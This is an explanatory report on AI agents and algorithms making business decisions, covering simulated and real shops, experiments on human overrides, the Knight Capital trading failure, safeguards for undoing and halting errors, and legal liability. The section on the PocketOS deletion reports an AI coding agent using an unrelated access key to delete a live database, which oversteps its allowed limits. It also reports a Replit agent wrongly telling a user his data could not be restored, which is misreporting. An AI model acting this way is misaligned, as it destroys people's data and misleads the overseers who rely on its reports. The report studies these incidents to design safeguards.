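Andon Labs has since given an agent a budget of $100,000 to run Andon Market, a full-sized shop in San Francisco with human staff. The shop has reportedly lost money. The agent forgot the shop's attendance policy, which is a serious fault because a manager has to apply the same rules to everyone. In August 2026 the shop dismissed an employee. People prompted the decision, reviewed it and carried it out, so the agent did not fire the employee on its own.

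An AI agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a news summary, reports sales of 44,000 kronor, roughly $5,000. According to the summary, Mona closed business deals, accepted promotional offers and hosted events, including one at a loss for publicity. The sales figure doesn't show whether the café made a profit, because it doesn't account for the cost of food, premises and staff. The model behind Mona changed along the way, so the café's results don't measure any single model's ability.

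### Did the simulated scores predict the real results?

Newer models earned more in the simulated vending machine, and Anthropic's real shop also did better with newer models. But the shop got better tools and stricter procedures at the same time, so its improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

The early simulations were a poor guide to what would go wrong in practice. Simulated agents forgot orders and misread delivery dates, but in Anthropic's office the expensive failures came from friendly people asking for favours. Andon Labs used what it learnt from its real machines to add dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2. These additions make the test more realistic, but it can only include tricks that somebody has already thought of. Simulated customers are unlikely to propose an onion contract or report a fake election, as real customers did.

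The financial results of the simulation and the real shop aren't comparable either. A simulated agent pays $2 a day for its location and never has to hire anyone, while Andon Market must pay for premises and staff. A model that turns $500 into $15,000 in the simulator could easily lose money in a real shop even if its decisions were just as good.

A company choosing a model would want to know whether the simulated ranking holds in practice. Results from the real shops can't show this, because each shop ran on one model at a time, with different customers and tools. The detailed accounts of Project Vend and of Andon Labs' seven machines also cover models from 2025, while the scores for Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 come from the simulated machine.

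Andon Labs already has much of what it would need to compare simulated and real performance properly. It could have five models run five similar office vending machines, rotate them monthly so that each model serves every office, and record both the profit and every human correction. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, so an exact match between the real and simulated rankings would be unlikely to occur by chance.

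## Does human review improve the decisions?

An employee at Anthropic kept the office shop out of an illegal onion contract, but people had also approved every purchase in the months when the shop lost money. Such cases can't show whether human review helps, because nobody ran the same shop without it. Several experiments have compared results with and without human judgement. In these experiments, people raised profits when they had information the system lacked, but lowered them when they overrode a system that already made better decisions than they did.

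### A stock-ordering game with 69 players

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) first tested ordering software by itself. They built 1,320 test cases, 720 with artificial demand and 600 based on past sales at the fashion chain H&M. In a third of the cases, some orders never arrived. The score is profit as a share of what the shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over, with losses counted as zero.

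A standard formula, a base stock rule with an upper limit on each order, scored 0.445 on average. The language model Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.494 by itself and 0.538 when it reviewed the formula's order and could change it. The model coped better than the formula with lost orders and changes in demand. But when demand only fluctuated around a steady average, the formula scored 0.80 and the model by itself 0.65, partly because the model treated random fluctuations as trends.

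Then 69 volunteers in a classroom played the game with three H&M products: swimwear, a blazer and trousers. Each person was meant to play all three, with a different division of work for each. Some didn't finish, which left 187 results.

| Who decides | Score with people | Same software without people |
|---|---|---|
| A person who sees the formula's order | 0.466 | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's order, the language model's order and the model's reasons | 0.534 | 0.482 |
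| The language model, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 | 0.482 |

The gains in the first two rows are statistically significant. The small loss in the third is within the margin of error. People did clearly better when they could change each order than when they could only send advice such as "make more generous orders".

Players helped with the trousers by allowing for lost orders. One order in four never arrived, but the formula kept counting lost orders as stock on the way. Suppose the target is 120 units, the shop has 40, and an order for 50 has disappeared. The formula orders 120 − 40 − 50 = 30 units, while a player who has given up on the missing order asks for 80. The language model sometimes allowed for the lost orders and sometimes followed the formula. Players also ordered fewer blazers than the model in summer and more towards autumn.

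A higher average doesn't prove that anyone beat both the software and their own unaided result. Weak players might have copied the model while strong ones ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore worked out a minimum for the share of people who gained from the combination:

share who gained ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t) at any score t

Each person's score with the language model's help is compared with the better of two scores, their own without the model and the model's own. If 70% of people are at or below 0.5 on the better of those two scores, but only 40% are with the model's help, at least 30% must have gained. The largest such gap at any score gives the estimated minimum share who gained, which was 60% for the swimwear, 30% for the blazer and 36% for the trousers. Luck inflates these estimates somewhat, because each uses the largest gap between two groups of only about 20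 people. For the blazer, the average gain was close to zero, so if some players gained, others must have lost.

The game probably overstates the value of human judgement. Both kinds of software scored lower on these three products than on the full set of test cases, so players had more to correct than usual. Players also saw the true demand even when they had sold out, which real buyers don't, and they dealt with one product at a time, whereas a buyer may have thousands. On the other hand, the players had no money or grades at stake, and experienced buyers might have done better. The study's language models were fast, cheap ones from 2025, and newer models may overlook less.

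### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Researchers studied overrides in real businesses before language models. Van Donselaar and colleagues found in 2010 that store managers often changed an automatic replenishment system's orders, according to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022). In a later field experiment, reported in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), managers delayed orders that the system recommended and placed orders when it recommended none.

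In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested how letting merchants override a car-parts retailer's decision software affected profit. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but the effect depended on the product's age. Merchants did better than the software on products with growing sales, which have little history for software to learn from, and worse on mature and declining ones.

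Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report in *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”* that only 521 of the 17,476 products at one spare-parts chain were growing. If overrides helped only on growing products there too, the chain could allow them on just those products and leave the other 97% of its range to the software.

Alibaba's buyers used to be free to ignore an algorithm's recommendations, but in a trial from August 2020 to November 2021, the algorithm's orders were final. *AI vs. human buyers*, a 2023 paper by three Alibaba employees and Linwei Xin of the University of Chicago's business school, reports that stockouts were less frequent and inventory was lower with the algorithms than with human buyers.

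The pandemic explains part of the difference. When supplies were short, buyers placed larger orders, but suppliers took longer to fill large orders and delivered a smaller share of them. So products under human control had larger orders and more stockouts, Xin said in Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. For goods with $10 million in daily sales, the researchers estimated that the algorithms' benefit was $19 million to $31 million a year, or roughly 0.5% to 0.8% of sales.

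The algorithms did best with slow-moving products such as toilet brushes, and people kept control of the top sellers. This division of work ended with Alibaba's newer policy, which computes orders for its whole range.

Demand planners, who adjust sales forecasts before their company places orders, also have a mixed record. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones. One possible reason is that planners usually make large cuts in response to specific news, such as the loss of a big customer, whereas optimism alone can lead them to raise a forecast slightly.

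### Zalando blocks its managers' prices

The most direct test of overrides comes from Zalando, where an algorithm sets discounts each week. The manager of each product category can replace the algorithm's discount with a deeper one. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) let managers propose overrides as usual, then blocked some at random without telling them.

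For each override, the researchers compared the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. The first experiment was deliberately cautious and included only the half of the overrides that looked worst on this comparison, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Over 15 days, blocking these overrides raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and improved profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because profit was probably close to zero with the overrides in place, since some of these products made money and others lost it.

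The second experiment blocked overrides of every quality, in a trial that covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. Managers had overridden about 7% of the prices. Blocking those overrides raised prices by 14% and cut revenue by 38%, but overall profit didn't change significantly. Blocking the half with the better predictions reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to increase it, as in the first experiment, but this time the increase could have been due to chance.

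Why did managers make both kinds? They know about fashion trends that don't yet show in the sales data, and they pick out the products where they think the algorithm is wrong. They can also exceed the system's safety limits, such as its maximum weekly price change. But a manager's discount applies in every country, even if a shoe is selling well in Poland and badly in Spain, whereas the algorithm sets a separate discount for each country. Some managers also told the researchers that they distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked.

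Like Zalando's campaign tests, these experiments ended before anyone could see how much the unsold stock would later sell for. Managers often increase discounts to clear surplus stock, so blocking their overrides may look more profitable than it is.

### Is the pair better than its better half?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, put the question more generally. They combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews, and in over 95% of the combinations a person made the final choice. The effects below are in standard deviations, which puts different tasks on one scale:

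| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but a company free to choose would on average have got better results from people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better. Where the law or safety rules out full automation, the relevant comparison is in the first row. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

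In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People working alone could identify fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time, and people working with the AI scored 69%, less than the AI alone. On the other task, classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

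Some arithmetic shows why that matters. Let a be the share of cases the system gets right, c the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Then

accuracy after review = a − a × s + (1 − a) × c

and review helps only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). With a system that is right 73% of the time, the reviewer must be 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. At 90% the ratio is 9, and at 99% it is 99. A reviewer who was useful last year can therefore become harmful when the software improves, without getting any worse at the job. (The formula treats all mistakes as equally costly, which in business they rarely are.)

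On the hotel reviews, people working with the AI scored 69%, but they would have scored 73% if they had accepted all of its answers. They must therefore have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. Trusting the AI too much can make review useless, but the result can be worse than the AI's own only if people reject answers that were right.

The stock-ordering game is an exception to the average pattern. The language model alone scored slightly higher than people working with just the formula (0.482 against 0.466), but people with the model did better than either. Baek and colleagues think this happened because people and the model reasoned in similar ways but made different mistakes. Players could also move an order part of the way towards their own estimate, whereas most of the experiments in the meta-analysis asked people to choose from a fixed set of answers.

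### Price advice that sellers can ignore

The option to override also affects whether people use a system. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* with 300 people in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Two sellers offered the same product, which cost them nothing. In each round they chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 computerised customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was 4 or less. If the prices were equal, the sellers split the customers.

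The sellers played five games, each with many rounds. A hundred had no algorithm, another hundred could let an algorithm set all their prices for a whole game, and the last hundred could get the algorithm's recommended price each round and change it.

The algorithm was designed only to maximise long-run profit, and it had learnt to keep prices high by playing simulated games against other programs. It started at 4, the price that maximised the two sellers' combined profit. If the other seller charged less, it switched to 1 and stayed there until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4. Participants practised against it beforehand and knew that two sellers who both used it would do well.

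| Arrangement | Average share choosing the algorithm | Average market price in the fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 3.12 |
| Full outsourcing | 53% | 2.72 |
| Advice that can be overridden | 82% | 2.22 |

People were much more willing to use the algorithm when they could overrule it, though use declined over the five games in both groups. Across the games, between 45% and 86% of people chose it. Full outsourcing led to the highest prices in the first game, but by the fifth, prices were highest where nobody had an algorithm.

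With full outsourcing, the problem came from sellers who kept control of their own prices. In about a third of the markets with one algorithm and one person, the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm. A person who charges 3 when the algorithm charges 4 wins all 60 customers and earns 180, but earns only 30 in the next round, at a price of 1. The total is 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4. The algorithm's owner earns only 30 over the same two rounds. Normann and colleagues conclude that these people were willing to lose money to beat their opponent. Many of the owners then stopped using the algorithm.

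When the algorithm only gave advice, users lowered their own profits by departing from it. When it recommended a price of 4, they followed it only 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game, and otherwise usually charged less. When it recommended 1, about a third or more charged a higher price. They seem to have been trying to restore cooperation, but they delayed the return to 4, because the algorithm would go back to 4 only after both sellers had charged 1. Each seller earned 120 per round when both had outsourced their pricing to the algorithm, compared with 69 when both only took its advice.

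The overrides cost the sellers money but lowered the prices their customers paid, which is the result a competition regulator would want. In a real market, human review could weaken the tacit collusion that pricing programs sometimes produce, although the sellers in this experiment weren't pricing managers and had only one product to price.

### Too little trust and too little attention

Algorithm aversion is researchers' term for reluctance to use software even when it does better than people, and visible mistakes make it worse. Normann and colleagues cite a 2017 forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which one obvious error made people rely much less on an algorithm's advice, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect. This reaction is a problem for any system that deals with chance. The best sandwich order, 12, still leaves the shop short on 30% of days, and an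 owner who sees each empty shelf as an error will soon start changing good orders.

One remedy is to let people adjust the output. In a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, also cited by Normann and colleagues, people used an algorithm more when they could modify its forecasts, but their changes made the forecasts less accurate. A company may still benefit from accepting slightly worse results if its staff would otherwise refuse to use a good system, as WM's staff did with its first two routing programs.

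Automation bias is hard to detect. If a system makes one bad decision in 200, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time, and their approval records look the same as those of a careful reviewer who had nothing to correct. The reviewer also has little reason to keep looking, since 199 out of 200 checks change nothing.

The number of cases also makes review harder. The spare-parts chain had 24 merchants for its 17,476 products, or about 730 each. At 30 seconds per product, each merchant would need about six hours to review their share once. Before Alibaba's trial, one buyer could be responsible for thousands of products, which Xin described as tedious work that easily led to mistakes. The algorithms cut the number by 70%. At Zalando, a second group of managers approves the category managers' overrides in batches of up to thousands of products, checking only whether the overall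 discount fits the country's targets.

### When a reviewer adds something

A reviewer needs information that the system lacks. Chen and colleagues analysed a simple case, in which a petrol station manager won't go above a certain price:

final price = the lower of the algorithm's price and the manager's cap

If a pricing algorithm recommends $5.10 a gallon but the manager has capped the price at $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80, the price is $5.00. Researchers proved that such a cap usually adds nothing once the algorithm has plenty of data and keeps improving with more. They found three exceptions, none of which more data of the same kind would fix: the algorithm doesn't know something important, such as competitors' prices; it assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand; or its data contain errors.

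Even then, the company may not need a person to check each price, because software can apply a cap. A cap would also have caught the $23 million textbook that *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) gives as an example of unsupervised pricing software. People are more useful when a decision depends on information that nobody has turned into a rule, such as a supplier's phone call warning that a factory is about to close.

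Reviewers also need few enough cases to think about each one. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled how each salesperson at an aluminium retailer had priced in the past. Showing salespeople their own model's price raised profits by 11%, apparently because the model was more consistent from day to day than the person it imitated. The researchers calculated that the model would earn more than the salesperson on most quotes but less on unusual or complicated ones, so they propose a mixture of automated and human pricing. A merchant with 730 products who reviewed only the most unusual 5% would have about 36 to check, and could spend ten minutes on each in the same six hours.

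Sending unusual cases to reviewers depends on the software identifying them. The ordering formula could not flag the missing trousers because it did not account for lost orders. A company can cover part of this gap by also giving reviewers a small random sample of ordinary cases, and by letting them step in when they learn something the system has no data on.

Finally, the company has to find out whether its own reviewers help, which it can't judge from the number of overrides. It can test this directly with Zalando's method, by recording every proposed override, carrying out a random half of them, and comparing the results once the goods have sold.

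## How are automated errors noticed, stopped and undone?

A clerk who pays out a refund by mistake usually does so once, and the next clerk makes a different mistake. A faulty program makes the same mistake in every case it handles, and in unattended operation it carries on until somebody notices. The cost depends on three quantities:

exposure = decisions per minute × loss per decision × minutes until stopped

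Suppose a large online retailer's software starts refunding €20 to customers who aren't owed anything. At 200 refunds a minute for 45 minutes, it gives away 200 × 20 × 45 = €180,000. A clerk making the same mistake once every three minutes would give away €300 in that time. Tests before release make such faults rarer, but a company also has to limit the damage from the ones that get through.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

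Knight Capital was an American firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software flooded the market with unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

The fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg. The change was harmless as long as Power Peg stayed off.

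In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the old Power Peg function, and reused Power Peg's switch to turn the new code on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, so on that server the switch still started Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders. It kept sending them after the customers' orders were complete, because another part of Knight's software had registered the completion but the router never received that information.

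Staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, presumably because it was the latest change. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reports that Knight's buying had pushed many prices up, and that its losses apparently came from selling those shares back for less. The SEC puts the final loss at over $460 million.

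In terms of the formula, the loss was $115 per trade at about 89,000 trades a minute, or roughly $10 million a minute, for 45 minutes. If the loss had grown evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

After the trades, Knight's share price fell by 75% in two days, and at least two financial firms stopped sending it orders for a time (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). Knight later took a further charge of $143 million for its weakened brand and competitive position (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

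### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). About 30 hours later, the company's founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

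The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It used an access key from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single command removed the live database and, as far as Crane could tell, its recent backups.

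The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway then recovered the database. Railway employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that apparently all the data was recovered, and reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, confirming the recovery. The recovery could not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday or bring back any customers who had gone elsewhere.

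A delay would have prevented most of this. Railway already held deletions for 48 hours when customers made them through its website, but not when a program sent the command directly. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to all deletions.

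Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't examine whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### What can be reversed and what can only be compensated

Restoring a file returns it to its earlier state. A company can't restore a mistaken delivery in this way, but it can collect the goods and pay for the trouble. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide an AI agent's actions into five classes. The examples here are from retailing:

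| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| No effect | Look up how many units are in stock |
| Restorable | Change a draft price list that nobody outside has seen |
| Compensable | Order 500 units instead of 50, then cancel for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Lock a supplier's account, so that a person has to restore access |
| Irreversible | Email one supplier's confidential prices to another |

Under one scheme, an action counts as restorable only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A log of every price change therefore isn't enough if customers have already bought at the wrong price.

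Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use. They labelled 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible, which is more than half of the 203 that change something. These are draft labels. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the draft labels had.

Even a reversible action gets harder to undo with time. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a person then added work to it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the later work. A program that merged the versions kept the later work if it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits affected the same line. PocketOS probably faced this problem too. The rental firms had been working from the old backup, so replacing it with the recovered database would have erased any bookings they had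 taken since.

Programmers have planned for compensation since at least 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem described the "saga", a long task in which every step has its own compensating action. If an agent reserves a lorry and then warehouse space but fails to buy the goods, it releases the space and then cancels the lorry. *POLAR* (2026) describes newer systems that apply the same pattern to AI agents. The pattern's weakness is that a compensating action may fail or cost more than expected. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the roughly 140 stocks it examined, so Knight could reverse most of its trades only by making the opposite ones at worse prices.

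*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent can always return to an earlier point in its own memory, but this doesn't undo the payments it has made or the emails it has sent. If it goes back to a point before it paid a supplier and has no outside record of the payment, it may pay again.

Companies also can't rely on an agent to tell them what they can recover. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, deleted a customer's live data and told him that restoring it wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself.

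### Limits, alarms and halts

Since many actions can't be fully undone, most of the benefit comes from stopping errors early. A limit on each action catches an order for 5,000 units instead of 50, but misses a small error that the system repeats thousands of times. In the refund example, a limit of €100 per refund would stop nothing, while a limit of €10,000 an hour on all refunds together would stop the software after 500 refunds, or two and a half minutes. The hourly limit would have to be higher than the shop's normal refunds in its busiest hour, so it can't catch errors that lose money slowly.

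Knight limited the price of each order, but the rule didn't apply to the orders that caused the trouble. It also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. At the average rate that morning, the shares would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the router.

Alarms work best when they measure results rather than inputs. A check on inputs can confirm that the sales data arrived and that every price is positive, even while the software uses that data to place thousands of bad orders. There was nothing wrong with the 212 orders that entered Knight's router, but the router sent out millions in response. The SEC faulted the company for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have revealed the discrepancy.

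Knight had a screen that showed its positions, and senior staff saw them growing as soon as the market opened. But the screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. More alarms aren't always better, though. If a company checks 500 measures every hour and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, staff will get 12 false alarms a day and may come to overlook alarms, as Knight's staff overlooked the 97 emails.

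An automatic halt stops a system without waiting for people to work out what an alarm means. Some of Knight's trading strategies shut down when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no such rule. The exchanges had circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock after a sharp price move. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes the SEC's chair as saying that these recently introduced breakers had helped to limit the event's impact.

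The company also has to decide what happens while an automated system is stopped. Stopping refunds for an hour annoys some customers, but if stock-ordering software stops for a week, the shelves empty. It may be safer to repeat last week's stock orders until someone finds the fault.

Halts and other automatic safeguards can also fail. On 12 November 2026, a software defect disabled some of the servers that carry Microsoft's email and office services. The network redirected their traffic to healthy servers, which spread the problem until over 80% of these servers had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). A separate mechanism meant to contain the outage also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Microsoft says that no AI agent was involved. The system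 queued the delayed emails and later delivered all of them.

### Fallbacks and records

After the software is stopped, the work still has to continue, and people can rarely match the software's speed. If a person needs 30 seconds per case, replacing software that makes 200 decisions a minute would take 100 people. A realistic fallback is a simpler process, such as paying all refunds under €10 automatically, having staff decide the largest ones and letting the rest wait.

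Another common fallback is to restore the previous version of the software. At Knight this made things worse, because the previous version contained the fault. The company had no procedure for responding to a serious incident or deciding when to disconnect the router from the market. A rehearsal on a copy of the system could have shown that removing the new code would start Power Peg.

To find a fault and correct its effects, staff need to know what the system did and why. A useful record of each decision includes the data the system received, the software version, the action it chose and the action that took effect. With such records, the retailer could list all 9,000 mistaken refunds and contact the customers. Knight's unwanted shares went into an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares had come from.

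An agent's explanation can't replace a record of its actions. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. That may be right, but the agent composed the answer after the deletion. The saved command and the access key are better evidence of what happened.

### Checking again at the last moment

A decision can be out of date by the time it takes effect, as when an instruction reaches a factory machine that has since broken down. Similarly, if a customer cancels an order just after an agent has checked that it is ready to ship, the agent may ship it anyway. Making the check and the action a single step prevents this, because the order can't change in between.

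A difficulty is deciding which changes should block the action. The cancellation should, but a colleague's note about gift wrapping shouldn't. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several rules on 16 kinds of database operation, such as deleting a file or withdrawing someone's access. They deliberately changed the data at the worst moment, sometimes in a way that made the action unsafe and sometimes harmlessly:

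| Rule | Unsafe actions, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| Check first, then act as a separate step | 45.5% | – |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if this record has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Block if the required conditions no longer hold | 0% | 0% |

Checking first was no safer than not checking. The 45.5% reflects how often the researchers forced a dangerous change, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in a real company.

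The last rule looks perfect only because the researchers had listed the right conditions. When they tried five dangers that weren't on the list, the rule missed all five. A company that isn't sure it has listed everything may prefer to block too often. The company should also keep its own record of which version of the data the agent saw. When the language models supplied the version number themselves, some got it wrong, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions.

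Power Peg's original counting function was a check of this kind, since it stopped new orders once the customer's order was complete.

### Errors that nobody sees

All of these measures need some sign that something is wrong. If a shop's fraud filter accepts a stolen card, the bank soon demands the money back, but if the filter refuses an honest customer, the customer buys elsewhere and the shop records the refusal as a blocked fraud. Sales that a shop loses because it ordered too little stock are just as hard to see.

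Small errors can cost more than dramatic ones if they go unnoticed for longer. A fault that loses €2 a minute costs about €1.05 million over a year, nearly six times as much as the 45 minutes of mistaken refunds.

A shop can measure how often its fraud filter wrongly refuses orders by accepting a few refused orders at random. Suppose the filter refuses 1,000 orders a day, worth €50 each, and the shop accepts ten of them each day anyway. If 180 of the 300 customers accepted over a month turn out to be honest, about 60% of all refusals are mistakes, give or take 5 or 6 percentage points. The shop loses up to €6,000 to fraud during the test, but learns that it is turning away about €30,000 of good orders every day.

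### Systems that learn from their own mistakes

An unseen error can also grow if the system learns from the results. The sandwich shop's customers want 10, 12 or 15 sandwiches a day, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Suppose its software orders the average number sold per day in the previous month, starting from 12. On days when customers want 15, the shop sells only 12, so average sales are 11.4. The software then orders 11 on some days and 12 on others, which lowers average sales to about 11.0. They fall to 10.7 and then 10.5 over the next two months, and eventually approach 10.

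When the software orders 10 sandwiches a day, the shop sells out every day and the sales forecasts are exactly right. An alarm on forecast errors would not go off, even though expected profit has fallen from £33 to £30 a day. Alibaba and Amazon reduce this problem by estimating the demand they missed. The owner could also order 15 on a few random days to find out how many sandwiches people want. Those days would earn £31.50 on average, more than the £30 expected from ordering 10.

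A fraud filter can get stuck in the same way if the company retrains it on its own decisions and counts every refused order as fraud. The randomly accepted orders help because they provide examples that would otherwise be missing from the training data. Visible errors also create bad data. After the refund fault, the retailer would have to remove the 9,000 mistaken refunds from the training data, or the next version might learn that such customers should get refunds.

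### Staff who no longer know how to do the work

A manual fallback depends on people who can still do the job. Automation leaves fewer of them, with less practice, and Crane says that some of PocketOS's customers can't run their businesses without its software. *Is Everything Broken?*, a November 2026 post on the blog Rands in Repose, argues that layoffs removed people who knew how systems worked but had never written it down. The post is opinion without data, but Knight's failed repair shows how costly missing knowledge can be. Nine years after the company stopped using Power Peg, its staff removed the code that kept it switched off.

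Staff can keep their skills by regularly doing a small part of the work themselves. WM's software planned about 10% more jobs per hour than its planners did at the pilot sites, so a day of manual planning at one site each month would reduce that site's output for the day by roughly a tenth. A company with a simulator can have staff practise without losing any output. It can give buyers the data from a past week and have them place the orders by hand. Comparing their results with the software's would then help estimate how much a week without the software would cost.

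## Who is responsible for a decision no person made?

After staff stop a faulty refund program and correct what they can, someone has to bear the remaining loss. The people affected may also want to know what happened and whose fault it was. Paying, explaining and taking the blame are separate responsibilities that can fall to different people. A company can owe a customer money even if none of its employees did anything wrong, and an employee can deserve blame for a mistake that the employer pays for.

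The law is clearest about who must pay, which is usually the company that used the system. It requires an explanation only for some decisions, mainly those about a person's work, credit or access to services. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame when a system that learns from data does something nobody expected.

### The company that uses the software usually pays

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to a chatbot on Air Canada's website, passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading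 words".

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. According to its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal considered a chatbot just part of a company's website, and said customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid for the flights and the bereavement rate of $979.48, plus interest and fees.

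As Business Law Today points out, a tribunal rather than a court decided the case, so other judges don't have to follow the ruling. Moffatt won on negligence, because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

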